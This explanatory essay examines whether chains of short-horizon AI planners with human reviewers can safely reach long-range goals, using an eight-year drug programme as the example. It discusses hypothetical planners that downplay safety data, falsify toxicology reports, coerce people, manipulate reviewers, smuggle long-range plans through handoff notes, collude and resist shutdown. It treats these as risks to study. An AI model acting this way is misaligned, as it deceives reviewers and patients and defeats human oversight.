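# Reaching long-range outcomes by chaining short-horizon AI planners with human checkpoints

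## What the proposal is and where it came from

Chained planning organizes AI systems so that together they carry out a project lasting years, while each plans only a short way ahead. An AI system plans one step, people or machines do the work, a human reviews the result, and the same system or another plans the next step from the current situation. The idea draws on several published designs, the earliest from 2014, which differ in how far ahead the planners may look and what the human does.

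### A drug programme in 32 steps

Suppose a company wants to bring a new drug to patients in eight years. It has to pick a compound, test it in cells and animals, work out how to manufacture it, run three rounds of human trials and apply to a regulator. The company divides the eight years into 32 quarters. At the start of each quarter, an AI system called the *planner* receives the files and writes a plan for the next three months, covering which experiments to run, which suppliers to hire and what to spend. A human reviewer reads the plan alongside the results of the previous quarter, then approves it, changes it or stops the programme. Laboratory staff, contractors and other AI systems carry out the approved plan.

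The *project horizon*, the time from the start to the outcome the company wants, is eight years here. The *planning horizon*, how far ahead a single system looks when it chooses what to do, is three months. At each *checkpoint* between steps, the human reviewer can approve, change or stop the work. The 32 quarters have 31 checkpoints between them, and someone also has to approve the first plan.

The *handoff* is everything that one quarter leaves for the next. It includes notes, data and draft plans, but also things that no file contains, such as a half-built production line or volunteers who have already taken their first dose. The breadth of the definition matters because a five-year supply contract signed in quarter 4 constrains quarter 20 even if no one writes a note about it.

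Developers train a planner by rewarding some of its actions over others, and the *optimization horizon* is how far into the future those rewards lie. It can differ from the planning horizon. Suppose the developers run thousands of simulated drug programmes and score each quarterly plan by whether the regulator approves the simulated drug years later. The resulting planner writes three-month plans and looks short-sighted, but training has shaped each one for its effect in year eight. *Myopic training* instead rewards an action only for its immediate or near-term score.

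Even then, the score can reflect a long-term judgement if the person giving it is thinking about year eight. *Approval* here means a reviewer's estimate, made before anyone sees the results, of how useful a proposed action will be later.

### Why distant goals cause worry

The proposal responds to an old argument about goals. Money, computing power, information and freedom from interference help a system achieve whatever final result it pursues. A system pursuing a result in year eight will also do worse at it if someone switches the system off or changes its goal in year two. It therefore has reason to gain resources and resist correction, even though nobody gave it either aim. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) traces the risk to the same feature that makes such systems useful, because to solve a problem a system must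 not only understand the task but also find and put into action the plans and sub-goals that lead to the result.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) quotes one of the standard examples, which comes from a draft by Nate Soares. A superintelligent system receives the task of curing cancer, and the wording does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping people to experiment on.

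A milder version is more relevant to the drug programme. A planner that aims for regulatory approval in year eight has a reason, in year one, to play down an ambiguous liver reading, because a cautious reviewer might cancel the programme. It also has a reason to spread the budget among departments whose heads will later defend the programme. A planner with nothing to gain after the end of the quarter has much less reason to do either, because influence takes time to build and most of its benefits would come after the quarter ends.

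People disagree about whether a capable long-range planner could be built without such motives. The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats the link between long-range ability and wanting as close to a tautology, where "wanting" describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the open question is what happens when someone asks a capable system which action would bring about the most of some outcome. The system might pursue that outcome itself, or it might just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

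If an AI can't be good at long-range planning without also pursuing long-range outcomes, then shortening its planning horizon is one of the few ways to reduce the hazard, and doing so will reduce performance. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued, however, that humans with short-horizon AI tools would be at little disadvantage against AI systems that plan over the long term. If an AI can plan well over the long term without pursuing long-range outcomes itself, it may be acceptable as an adviser, and safety has to come from how people use its advice.

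### Approval in place of a goal

Christiano published the earliest of the designs, called approval-directed agents, in December 2014. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating that a human overseer would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It never compares outcomes in the world and picks the one it ranks highest.

The agent acts on a prediction of the overseer's rating, so the overseer doesn't have to be present. The overseer gives real ratings only occasionally, and these are used to improve the prediction. This is looser than a checkpoint, where a human does review the work, but it allows much finer steps. An approval-directed agent could apply the rule to each reagent order in the drug programme, hundreds of times a day.

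Christiano proposed that the overseer give higher ratings to actions it expects to have better consequences. The long-range goal therefore still guides the agent, but through the overseer's rating of each action. This limits what the agent can do, because it takes only actions that look good both to itself and to its overseer. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

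The design is attractive because of how it fails. If a bored overseer rates carelessly, the agent does little, and the overseer will probably notice. By contrast, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could fix it.

The ratings still have to reflect how bad a bad outcome would be, as well as which action is best. Christiano's example was a bridge that might collapse, but the same problem can arise in a dosing decision. Suppose the planner estimates a 1% chance that a dose will kill volunteers, and assumes the reviewer knows for certain whether it will. If the reviewer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, giving the dose has an expected rating of 0.99 and withholding it has 0.01, so the planner gives the dose.

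The length of each plan submitted for approval also matters. An agent that searches over long sequences of actions for the one whose description earns the most approval may find a description that manipulates the overseer as propaganda would. An agent that submits single actions has less room to do this. Thirty-two quarterly plans should likewise leave less room than one eight-year plan approved in a single vote, though a quarter's work is still a long sequence.

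Machine learning has its own methods of this kind, called myopic reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximize the sum of present and future rewards, while a myopic one maximizes only the reward for the current step. Algorithms in the TAMER family learn to take whichever action should earn the best human feedback next. In COACH, another such algorithm, the human gives feedback on how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. A person who can't do a backflip can teach a simulated body to do one this way, because they only need to recognize movements that help.

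The drawback is that the human reviewer takes over credit assignment, which means working out which early action led to a late result. If tablet formulation work in quarter 3 will matter in year six, the reviewer has to know that, because the planner isn't trained to find out. The reviewer also becomes responsible for avoiding harm that arrives late, and the planner can no longer discover a clever early sacrifice that no human would have thought to reward. The MONA training method, from researchers at Google DeepMind, joins these two lines of work by combining short-sighted training with far-sighted approval.

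### A planner whose world ends early

The designs so far get their short horizon from the feedback, but Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds it into the planning itself. Holtman describes an agent with two diagrams, one of a "learning world" and one of a "planning world". The learning world is the environment in which the agent acts and collects observations. The planning world is a model that the agent builds anew at every time step from the current state and what it has learned so far. The agent works out the best policy inside that model, then takes the action that policy recommends for the current state.

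For an ordinary agent, the planning world projects the real future as well as the agent's learning allows, and the best policy is the one that maximizes the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Holtman's *short time horizon agent* keeps the same environment, the same learning and the same reward function. The one change is that its planning world stops N steps ahead, so that the sum stops there too. Holtman calls such a planning world counterfactual because it is inaccurate on purpose: the real world carries on after N steps, and the agent carries on acting in it indefinitely.

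Cutting the sum off after one quarter is a stronger measure than discounting, because later rewards then count for nothing, however large they are. With discounting at a γ of 0.9 per quarter, a reward 32 quarters away still counts for about 3.4% of its size, so a reward thirty times as large as any near-term one would influence the first decision.

Holtman claims three benefits. The agent will never begin an investment in new capabilities that pays off only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Errors in the reward function about the far future do no immediate damage. And if people ever had to fight the agent outright, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

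Holtman's short-horizon agent is still quite different from a chain of planners. Its planning window slides, so if a step is one day and N is 90, the agent on day 80 is planning as far as day 170. In the quarterly programme, no planner's work carries into the next quarter until a human has reviewed it. Holtman's definition includes no reviewer, and the same agent plans, chooses and acts.

Holtman's paper puts human control in a separate agent, which has an emergency stop button, a timer that halts it after a fixed number of steps, and an automatic stop if its measured ability to achieve its goals rises too high. The timer is there in case the human overseers become unable to act. A checkpoint can give the same protection, but only if the programme halts when nobody approves the next plan, rather than treating silence as consent.

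Holtman's discussion of the stop button also shows a limit of short horizons. The button has no effect in that agent's planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to guard against anyone pressing it. But an agent rewarded for making paperclips might still plan to threaten people into helping, and the threats would work better if people could not reach the button. Holtman makes this point about an agent with no horizon limit, but it can also apply to an agent with a short horizon. The cut-off does not exclude coercion or a falsified toxicology report if it raises the agent's reward within N steps, and three months is ample time for a falsified report to do that.

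### Drexler's services and agencies

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, took a different approach. In his 2019 report, he argues that advanced AI can take the form of many services, each performing some task, and that no single agent has to do everything. He expects competition to push decisions in missile defence and high-frequency trading to machines, because there is no time for a human to decide. But strategies unfold over months and years, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed.

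Drexler reasons that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so the people in charge lose little by choosing for themselves. The system should describe each option's costs, benefits and risks without putting them all on one scale, and it need not tailor the options to steer people toward a particular choice. Adopting a long-term strategy doesn't commit anyone to it for the long term, because people normally revise strategies as circumstances change.

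The report answers the cancer example with a chapter on biomedical research. Drexler points out that real research consists of very different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money, managing projects and treating patients. It is hard to imagine developers handing all of that to one generic system as a single task. Law and institutional rules also require human oversight in medicine. AI tools could strengthen that oversight, for instance by describing what a research proposal would mean for people, or by predicting which parts people would object to so that reviewers can focus their limited attention there.

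In 2023 Drexler recast the scheme as an "open agency" and gave drug development as an example of a task that suits it. Several generative models receive goals as prompts and write competing plans. Most of these plans are discarded, and AI critics help people compare the rest. Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, with budgets and schedules, while separate monitors report on progress and guide revisions.

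The same text includes the caveat that the architecture specifies roles but not how capable the system in each role may be. Arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them.

So Drexler's design does not require short-sighted planners. It would let a model plan all 32 quarters at once. Drexler limits the task of writing the plan, which might take two hours and a fixed amount of computing. The task ends when the document is delivered, even though the document covers eight years. The chain of quarterly planners also limits how far ahead each plan reaches. This difference goes back to the dispute about wanting. Drexler bets that a model can be good at long-range planning without pursuing long-range goals, and a strict limit on horizons is a safeguard in case he is wrong.

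An obvious objection to Drexler is that a plan that gets a new drug to patients has to anticipate obstacles, including people who oppose it. If the planning service is too narrow to do that, the agency will fail at its job, but if it is capable enough, the service itself may pose the entire original problem.

Drexler's answer is to rely on rivalry between the parts. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a January 2025 essay, assigns four roles: AI models propose plans, humans with AI advisers choose, specialized agents execute, and monitoring systems oversee and report to humans. It then reprints a list from the 2019 report of conditions that help or hinder collusion among AI systems. Small numbers of systems, shared histories, free communication, and repeated decisions with observable actions make collusion easier. Diverse systems, opposed tasks, narrow channels between systems, and fixed models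 that make "history-blind, single-move decisions" make it harder.

That last condition fits a one-off question much better than a drug programme. The planner for quarter 12 needs the programme's history, including which compounds failed and what the volunteers have taken. A chain is a series of repeated decisions in which each planner has access to the earlier moves, and the handoff is a channel between the planners. Anyone who applies Drexler's argument to a chain needs to show that it still holds once the handoff has restored some of the conditions that help collusion.

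Drexler's most recent writing keeps the design and develops the theory behind it. *The Resource Frame*, from November 2025, describes today's systems as having "responsive agency": they apply intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role, because developers optimized them for tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, out by mid-January 2026, accepts the classic argument that systems persistently pursuing unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Drexler argues that whether systems pursue goals this way depends on design choices, and that high capability alone does not make them do so. A bounded task that must be finished on time and within budget rewards using fewer resources.

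Support for the proposal comes mainly from an analogy with human institutions. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose, operating units do limited jobs, and spacecraft reach the Moon although nobody understands the whole project. The analogy deserves some weight, but it is not a test of AI systems in those roles. Drexler accepts in his notes that reward hacking and deceptive alignment (a system that only appears to share its developers' aims) remain as engineering problems. The Moon landings also show how well people doing bounded jobs can together achieve a goal years away, which is why some people are uneasy about doing the same with machines.

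Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep the authority to choose. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, finds much of the *Framework* essay sensible. In the same newsletter, though, Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes leaving research agents to run during a hike and a nap in an Uber, and planning "lieutenant agents" that would assign further tasks while Clark sleeps, so that no time is wasted. None of this is strategy in Drexler's sense, and it does not refute the prediction. But it suggests that there will be pressure to reduce the human role in any such arrangement, because people need sleep and the work slows down when it has to wait for them.

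Drexler's work has also inspired a more general way of dividing an agent into parts. On this view, an agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, and the capacity to plan and to act, and a different system can supply each of these. Management consultants, for example, already plan how to meet their clients' goals, and a board makes decisions for a company, a legal entity with no mind of its own. In the drug programme, the company sets the goal, the handoff provides much of the understanding, the AI system plans, and the laboratories act.

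The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the planners have no ulterior motives. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so it is clearly possible to plan for a goal without sharing it. It is much less clear whether developers can train a strong general planner that has no aims of its own.

The designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Who plans | Who chooses | Who acts | Who holds the long-range goal |
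|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly drug programme | AI planner, three months at a time | Human reviewer | Staff, contractors, AI systems | The company and its reviewer |
| Approval-directed agent | The agent | The agent, by predicted human rating | The agent | The overseer |
| Myopic reinforcement learning | The human, beyond the present step | The agent, by expected immediate feedback | The agent | The human who gives the feedback |
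| Holtman's short-horizon agent | The agent, N steps ahead | The agent | The agent | Its designers, outside the agent |
| Drexler's open agency | Competing AI models, over any horizon | Humans with AI advisers | Specialized agents with bounded tasks | The humans who set the goals and choose the plans |
| Split agency in general | A separate planning component | Depends on the split | Whichever part has the means | Whichever part supplies the goals |

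### Two objections

The last column gives only limited reassurance, because it records where the designers meant to put the long-range goal. A chain might still plan over the long range in one of two ways.

One objection is that the chain still steers over the long range. *Long-range steering* means choosing present actions for their effect on a distant outcome, whether one system does it or several parts do it together. A chain that works has to do this, or the drug would reach patients only by luck. The reviewer approves tablet work in quarter 3 because of its expected effect in year six, and a planner that has learned what reviewers approve will propose more work of that kind. As long as the reviewer understands why each plan is good, a human is steering with the planners' help. But if the reviewer cannot tell why a plan is good and tends to favour plans that leave the programme "well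 positioned", thirty-two such approvals could produce a programme with a large budget, many allies and no easy way to cancel it, even though no planner looked past the end of its own quarter.

The other objection is that the handoff carries a long-range plan from one planner to the next. For example, the planner in quarter 5 might leave a note that a certain supplier's contract should be renewed in quarter 9, and that the toxicology results need a certain framing until then. The next planner, working from the files, treats the note as part of the situation and passes it on. Each planner still has a three-month horizon, but the files contain an eight-year plan. A reviewer can read the files, but it is harder to see what a signed contract will rule out four years later, or to spot a harmless-looking phrase that only a later planner will act on. The company could shrink the handoff until it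 couldn't carry such a plan, but then the planner in quarter 12 would no longer know which compounds had failed.

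## How approval at each step can steer towards a distant outcome

A chain can steer towards a distant outcome even when every planner in it looks only one step ahead, depending on how each step is scored. If the score includes an accurate estimate of everything that will follow, always taking the best-scoring step produces the same actions as planning the whole project at the start.

### One-step choices that add up to a plan

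In this example of a single choice, there is no discounting, so later rewards count in full. Action A gives a reward of 5 now and nothing later, while action B gives 1 now and 10 later. In the drug programme, A might be a quick study that pleases investors this quarter, and B might be the tablet formulation work that nobody will need until year six.

A planner that looks only at the immediate payment compares 5 with 1 and takes A. Suppose the reviewer instead scores each action by its immediate payment plus the value they expect it to bring later. A scores 5 + 0 = 5 and B scores 1 + 10 = 11, so the planner takes B. The planner looks no further ahead than before. It still takes the larger number, but B's score now includes what the reviewer expects in year six.

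A *value function* is a rule that gives each situation the total reward expected from there on. Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states the condition that the best possible value function, V*, has to satisfy:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV*(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and γ is the discount factor. If chance affects the next situation, the average of V* over the possible next situations replaces V*(s′). A situation is worth the reward for the best next action plus the discounted worth of the situation that action leads to. With γ = 1, the expression in brackets equals 5 for A and 11 for B, so the starting situation is worth 11.

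The equation lets people solve a long problem backwards. Quarter 32 is the last, so each situation then is worth the most that can still be earned from it. People use those values to calculate the values for quarter 31, then quarter 30, and so on back to quarter 1. The quarter 1 values summarize all eight years, so a planner can use them to choose well without working through those years itself. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) states that any policy that always takes the best single step according to V* is optimal, and that every fixed optimal policy takes such steps.

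A planning horizon of one quarter therefore does not limit how well a chain can pursue an outcome in year eight, because the score accounts for what happens after the quarter ends. In a chain with human checkpoints, the reviewer has to supply that score, and no reviewer knows V* for a drug programme.

### Replanning over a short window

Engineers have worked with imperfect value functions for decades. In receding-horizon control, usually called model predictive control, a controller measures the current state and searches for the best sequence of actions over the next ℓ steps. It scores each sequence by adding the rewards from those steps to a terminal value, which stands for everything that comes after. It then carries out only the first action and plans again from the new state. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the 1960s and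 1970s, when chemical plants adopted it and it was part of the folklore of operations research.

Holtman's short-horizon agent also slides its window forward, but it has no terminal value, the score a planner gives to the state where its window ends. Suppose the 10 that B yields later falls just outside the window. Holtman's agent takes A, while a controller with an accurate terminal value takes B, although both search over the same number of steps. So to make a planner short-sighted, a company has to both shorten its window and keep the far future out of its terminal value.

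The chess program AlphaZero has the same structure, as Bertsekas points out. It searches through a long series of moves and countermoves, then uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting position. The network can also pick a move instantly, but AlphaZero doesn't play those moves directly because they are too inaccurate. Searching first makes up for much of the network's error. The older backgammon program TD-Gammon could search only one or two moves ahead because every roll of the dice multiplies the possibilities, so it relied far more on evaluating positions and simulating games from them. Both programs can play towards a win without searching to the end of the game.

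A quarterly chain resembles TD-Gammon more than AlphaZero, because the planning window is short compared with the project and much depends on someone's judgement of the position at the end of it. Staff also carry out the whole quarter's plan before anyone plans again, whereas a controller carries out only part of its plan before replanning.

### What a mistaken estimate costs

Suppose the estimate for any situation can be too high or too low by up to ε. A planner may then pick the worse of two actions, because the estimate is ε too high for where that action leads and ε too low for where the better one leads. Discounted by one step, the mistake costs at most 2γε. The planner can make another such mistake at the next step and every step after, so the total loss is at most

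2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound that reduces to this one when the planner's model of the world is exact.

Looking further ahead helps in a way that is easy to calculate. Efroni and colleagues show that choosing by an ℓ-step search is the same as choosing one step by an estimate that has already gone through Bellman's equation ℓ − 1 times. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, because it replaces part of the estimate with rewards the planner has worked out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search in the same terms, with the error shrinking by γ for each level. Putting the reduced error γ^(ℓ−1)ε into the one-step formula gives the general bound:

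loss ≤ 2γ^ℓ ε / (1 − γ)

The table below gives the results for γ = 0.95. The last column is for the case where each step earns between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 20 in total, and the estimate is wrong by up to half a point.

| Steps looked ahead | Largest possible loss | The same for ε = 0.5, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38ε | 19 |
| 10 | 23.9ε | 12 |
| 40 | 5.1ε | 2.6 |

With one-step choices, an error of half a point could in the worst case lose nearly everything. If a step is one quarter, 40 steps make ten years, which is longer than the drug programme. A 40-step window would therefore include the end of the project, and the planner would need no estimate. The formula still gives 5.1ε because it assumes a process that never ends.

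It also fails when γ = 1, because it then divides by zero. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) covers this undiscounted case. It divides a project of H steps into windows of h steps and allows an error of up to ε each time someone updates the value estimate. The loss is then at most (2H/h)ε. For the 32 quarters, this is 64ε with quarterly windows, 16ε with yearly windows and 8ε with two-year windows.

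These guarantees cover the worst case, and results are often much better. In the example, the reviewer can be wrong by almost 3 in each direction and the planner will still take B. With an error of 4 in each direction, A scores 5 + 4 = 9 and B scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the planner takes A and loses 6, which is less than the maximum loss of 8. In *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the classical bounds are too pessimistic for a standard class of engineering problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They derived a bound on the loss that shrinks with the square of the estimate's error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Bertsekas argues that a long enough search can make up for any estimate, however poor.

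Those results assume a good model of how actions change the world. Engineers have one for a chemical reactor, but nobody has one for eight years of drug development. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses why longer lookahead is less affected by a faulty value estimate, but its analysis also allows for errors in the model and for a search that misses the best sequence of actions. With longer steps, the result depends more on the planner's forecasts and less on the reviewer's judgement. With very short steps, it depends almost entirely on the reviewer's estimate of what comes later.

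What the reviewer estimates also matters. If the estimate is the true value of carrying on with some known way of working, then a reviewer who re-estimates as the project goes on and always picks the step with the best estimate will do at least as well as that way of working. An arbitrary estimate carries no such guarantee. A reviewer might therefore do better to ask how the company's usual team would finish the programme from here than to ask whether the programme is well positioned, since people have at least seen the usual team finish programmes.

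### Ngo's case against short-range scores

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used this mathematics to argue that myopic training is of little use as a safety measure.

1. Under myopic training, no credit flows back to an action from its later results.
2. For the agent to learn anything useful over a long project, the score must therefore contain somebody's estimate of the action's later effects.
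3. If people knew the ideal reward function, the best score they could give an action would be its full value under that function, like the 5 and the 11 above.
4. An agent trained on those scores and an agent trained in the ordinary way on the rewards both do well by the same means, which is working out where each action leads.
5. Conversely, for any approval scores whatever, there is a reward function that makes the same actions best for a long-range agent.

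Ngo concluded that short-range training does not in itself rule out dangerous long-range behaviour. His opponents in the discussion mostly agreed with him on a separate point, that an agent trained this way need not think short-sightedly.

The fifth claim rests on a conversion. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, the matching reward is

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The formula is Bellman's equation rearranged, with approval in place of value. It takes the total score for an action and subtracts the part that belongs to the future.

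In the example, approval is 5 for A and 11 for B. After A, the planner can earn nothing more, so the best later approval is 0. After B, it can collect the later payment of 10, so the best later approval is 10. With γ = 1, the conversion recovers the example's original payments: 5 − 0 = 5 for A, 11 − 10 = 1 for B, and 10 − 0 = 10 for collecting the later payment.

The conversion also works when the reviewer objects to something. Suppose the tablet work relies on a supplier with a poor safety record, and the reviewer approves B at only 3 while leaving the later score at 10. The objection acts as an 8-point penalty, making B's reward 3 − 10 = −7. A long-range agent then expects −7 + 10 = 3 from B and chooses A, which is worth 5, as the one-step planner does.

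Ngo thought this kind of supervision would have serious drawbacks. The developers of the Go program AlphaGo only needed a rule for who had won to train it. He estimated that they would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. Similarly, people can judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

### Which mistakes lead to catastrophe

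Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that approval and reward can be equivalent when both are perfect, but argued that small errors in approval are less dangerous. Because of instrumental convergence, a slightly wrong reward function can give the highest reward to a catastrophe. A small error in approval is unlikely to cause one, since the reviewer would have to approve of the steps leading to it.

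Shah's example was a racing game in which an AI-controlled boat went in circles because its automated reward function rewarded it for doing so. A person approving each action would not have approved the circling. He conceded that a person giving out rewards might also have stopped it, and claimed only that people are better at judging actions than at writing reward functions. He also thought the burden of forecasting was sometimes unavoidable, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action.

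Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. An agent rewarded for the number of berries has reason to gain resources and power. It also learns to do this if a reviewer approves actions according to how many berries they should lead to, provided the reviewer forecasts correctly. Shah answered that the reviewer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo responded that a reward function could penalize the same behaviour if its designers were equally able to notice it.

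Alex Turner, who has studied when optimal behaviour involves seeking power, objected that Ngo concluded too much from the conversion. Any behaviour, even random behaviour, is optimal under some reward function. If someone assigned approval by drawing numbers from a hat, the formula would still produce a matching reward, but it would not follow that the agent seeks power. Turner added that the conversion doesn't always work if the reward must depend only on outcomes. For example, two plans might leave the programme in the same position, one by open argument and the other by misleading a committee. A reviewer can approve one and reject the other, but a reward based only on the resulting position must treat them alike.

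He also pointed out that a dangerous course of action takes many steps and that the reviewer scores each one separately, so a large number of nearly independent judgements would have to combine to produce it. Ngo denied that the judgements are independent, because a reviewer who scores every action by whether it leads to the same distant goal uses the same forecast every time.

The risk depends heavily on whether the reviewer's errors are independent. Suppose a harmful outcome needs ten approvals, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one. If the errors are independent, the probability of all ten is one in ten billion. If they all come from a single mistaken belief, such as that a larger budget always helps the programme, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of holding it, the probability is one in ten. Real errors lie somewhere between these cases. Turner's argument is strong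 when the reviewer judges each quarter's plan on its own particulars, such as whether an experiment is sound or a supplier honest, but weak when the reviewer mostly judges how well each plan serves the goal for year eight. A chain with very short steps needs a lot of this second kind of judgement.

Ngo thought it misleading to judge the size of an error by counting the situations in which an approval score is wrong, because a small fault in how the reviewer arrives at scores can affect thousands of situations.

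Shah replied to the deeper worry by arguing that the reviewer need not forecast the consequences of everything. He thought people act on learned habits and rules most of the time, and reject some actions without working out the consequences. He also expected the reviewer to have AI assistance and to be more capable than the agent under review. Ngo doubted that approval without forecasts could train an agent to find strategies that work better than the ones people know. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how the approval is built, and researchers have since tried several ways of building it.

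### When the reviewer waits to see results

Reviewers have much less to forecast if they can see what an action led to before scoring it. Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. Under myopic training, someone has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the agent can be rewarded later, when a helpful reply arrives, and training then passes credit back to the email. Shah pointed out that a reviewer could also let a whole series of actions play out and then approve or disapprove each one. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would reduce the loss of performance.

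But scoring several steps only afterwards reopens a route to manipulation. Suppose an agent's actions over those steps mislead the reviewer into thinking the programme is in excellent shape. If the reviewer then scores the steps, they all get high marks and training strengthens all of them, just as if the agent had received one large reward at the end. Shah accepted that people who worry about manipulation over a certain number of steps should score the steps before that many have passed.

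In the drug programme, the reviewer reads last quarter's results before approving the next plan, but can still score each plan without waiting for its own results. If training uses only the score the reviewer gave the quarter 5 plan before quarter 5 began, the planner for that quarter isn't rewarded for making the results look good. If the company rescores that plan in quarter 8 based on what happened, and trains on the new score, it does reward a planner for making the results look good. The company can therefore use results freely to decide what to do next, but has to be more careful about using them to score what it has already done.

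Scoring early also gives the agent less reason to plan ahead to tamper with its score. Ngo's equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If the agent can raise its score at certain moments, an ordinary agent has reason to work towards those moments over many steps, while a myopic one at most learns to exploit them when it happens to reach them. Abram Demski made a related point about the berry collector. An agent scored only for its present step gains nothing by building the means to fool the reviewer later, because the reviewer won't approve of that step.

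Ngo thought some manipulation was still possible with early scoring. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with a reviewer who scores each paragraph before the agent writes the next. To judge the opening, the reviewer predicts how the book will continue. If the agent would go on to fill the novel with propaganda for AI, an accurate prediction would include that propaganda, which may sway the reviewer in favour of the opening. A less detailed prediction would be safer, but Ngo thought it would be too vague for judging good plans. For example, a reviewer can't approve making bolts for a rocket in advance without foreseeing which ones it will need.

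That last inference seems hasty for a drug programme. A reviewer can know that tablets will be necessary in year six, and approve work on them in quarter 3, without predicting any sentence the planners will later write. But the more detail the reviewer takes from the planner's account of the future, the more the case resembles the novel.

### Is the plan itself the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that the danger arises even if the AI only writes a plan and people carry it out. In a September 2021 dialogue with Ngo about a system that writes plans for humans to look at, Yudkowsky asked how the system chooses which plans to show. He argued that if it picks the ones humans will approve, it is already choosing actions for their consequences. If it instead picks plans that achieve the stated goal, those plans still steer the world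 towards a particular result when someone follows them. If a superintelligence were designing tiny machines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a human retype its instructions into an email to the laboratory.

He described a malfunctioning time machine to show that the danger doesn't require a scheming mind. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but it emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, the machine's output will tend to bring that about.

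MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April 2023, states the claim most clearly. It considers a plan drawn at random from all possible plans, favouring short ones, when all we know is that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. MIRI expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. A plan for something so hard usually has to build up a great deal of capability, and it is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search for a plan rather than to whoever decides or acts.

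In a November 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Shah argued that human execution helps, because a plan can cause a catastrophe only if the people carrying it out fail to notice where it leads. He claimed that this raises the level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough to matter, but not that it solves the problem. Yudkowsky answered that a plan simple enough for people to see where it leads would be too weak to achieve anything decisive. He had in mind plans with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check.

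All of this concerns plans that some search has found as a whole, but in a chain, perhaps nobody searched for the whole plan. Ngo gave a similar example in the September dialogue, that of writing a poem line by line. He might look only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of possibilities, yet the finished poem is highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to search, and that the strength of the search matters more than how it works.

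Suppose each quarter's planner offers four plans and the reviewer picks one. Nobody compares more than four plans at a time, but over 32 quarters the choices select one path from 4³², or about 18 billion billion. If each choice is well informed about year eight, the chain has carried out a very selective search without anyone having the whole plan in mind. If the choices take no account of year eight, they still select a single path, but the selection is effectively random with respect to the year-eight outcome.

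The claim about plans therefore applies to a chain only if something has matched its choices to the distant outcome. Yudkowsky gives the example of a cat, which doesn't appear to search through imagined plans as people do. Its reactions still all contribute to catching the mouse, because evolution and its own past failures adjusted them until they did. A chain's choices could be adjusted in a similar way if developers trained its planners on the final results of simulated programmes, or if an industry kept copying whichever chains had succeeded. The claim would then apply even though no planner looks past the quarter.

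When the only such influence is a human reviewer's foresight, MIRI's argument applies less strongly. The argument depends on drawing plans at random from those that work, and a plan that has passed 31 checkpoints is far from random, because each part had to look acceptable to a person at the time. MIRI does not claim that every successful plan is dangerous, and the checkpoints should remove many of the worst. However, a reviewer can reject only the problems they recognize, and their foresight also limits how hard a goal the chain can reach. A company that wants results no human could have foreseen will need something other than human foresight to choose its plans.

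### Who does the steering

Even a reviewer who makes every choice can choose only from the actions the planners propose, so the outcome depends on those proposals as well as on the reviewer's aims. Suppose the example also included an action C that yields 4 now and 9 later, a total of 13, which is more than either A or B. If the planner proposes only A and B, the reviewer will choose B, which totals 11, and may never learn that C existed.

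This can happen without the planner having a hidden motive. A planner trained on past approvals will tend to stop proposing the kinds of plan that reviewers have turned down, and it may leave out C because C looks too much like one of them. The effect can also build up. If all four plans each quarter use the same supplier, the reviewer may choose the best one every time and still leave the company unable to do without that supplier by year five.

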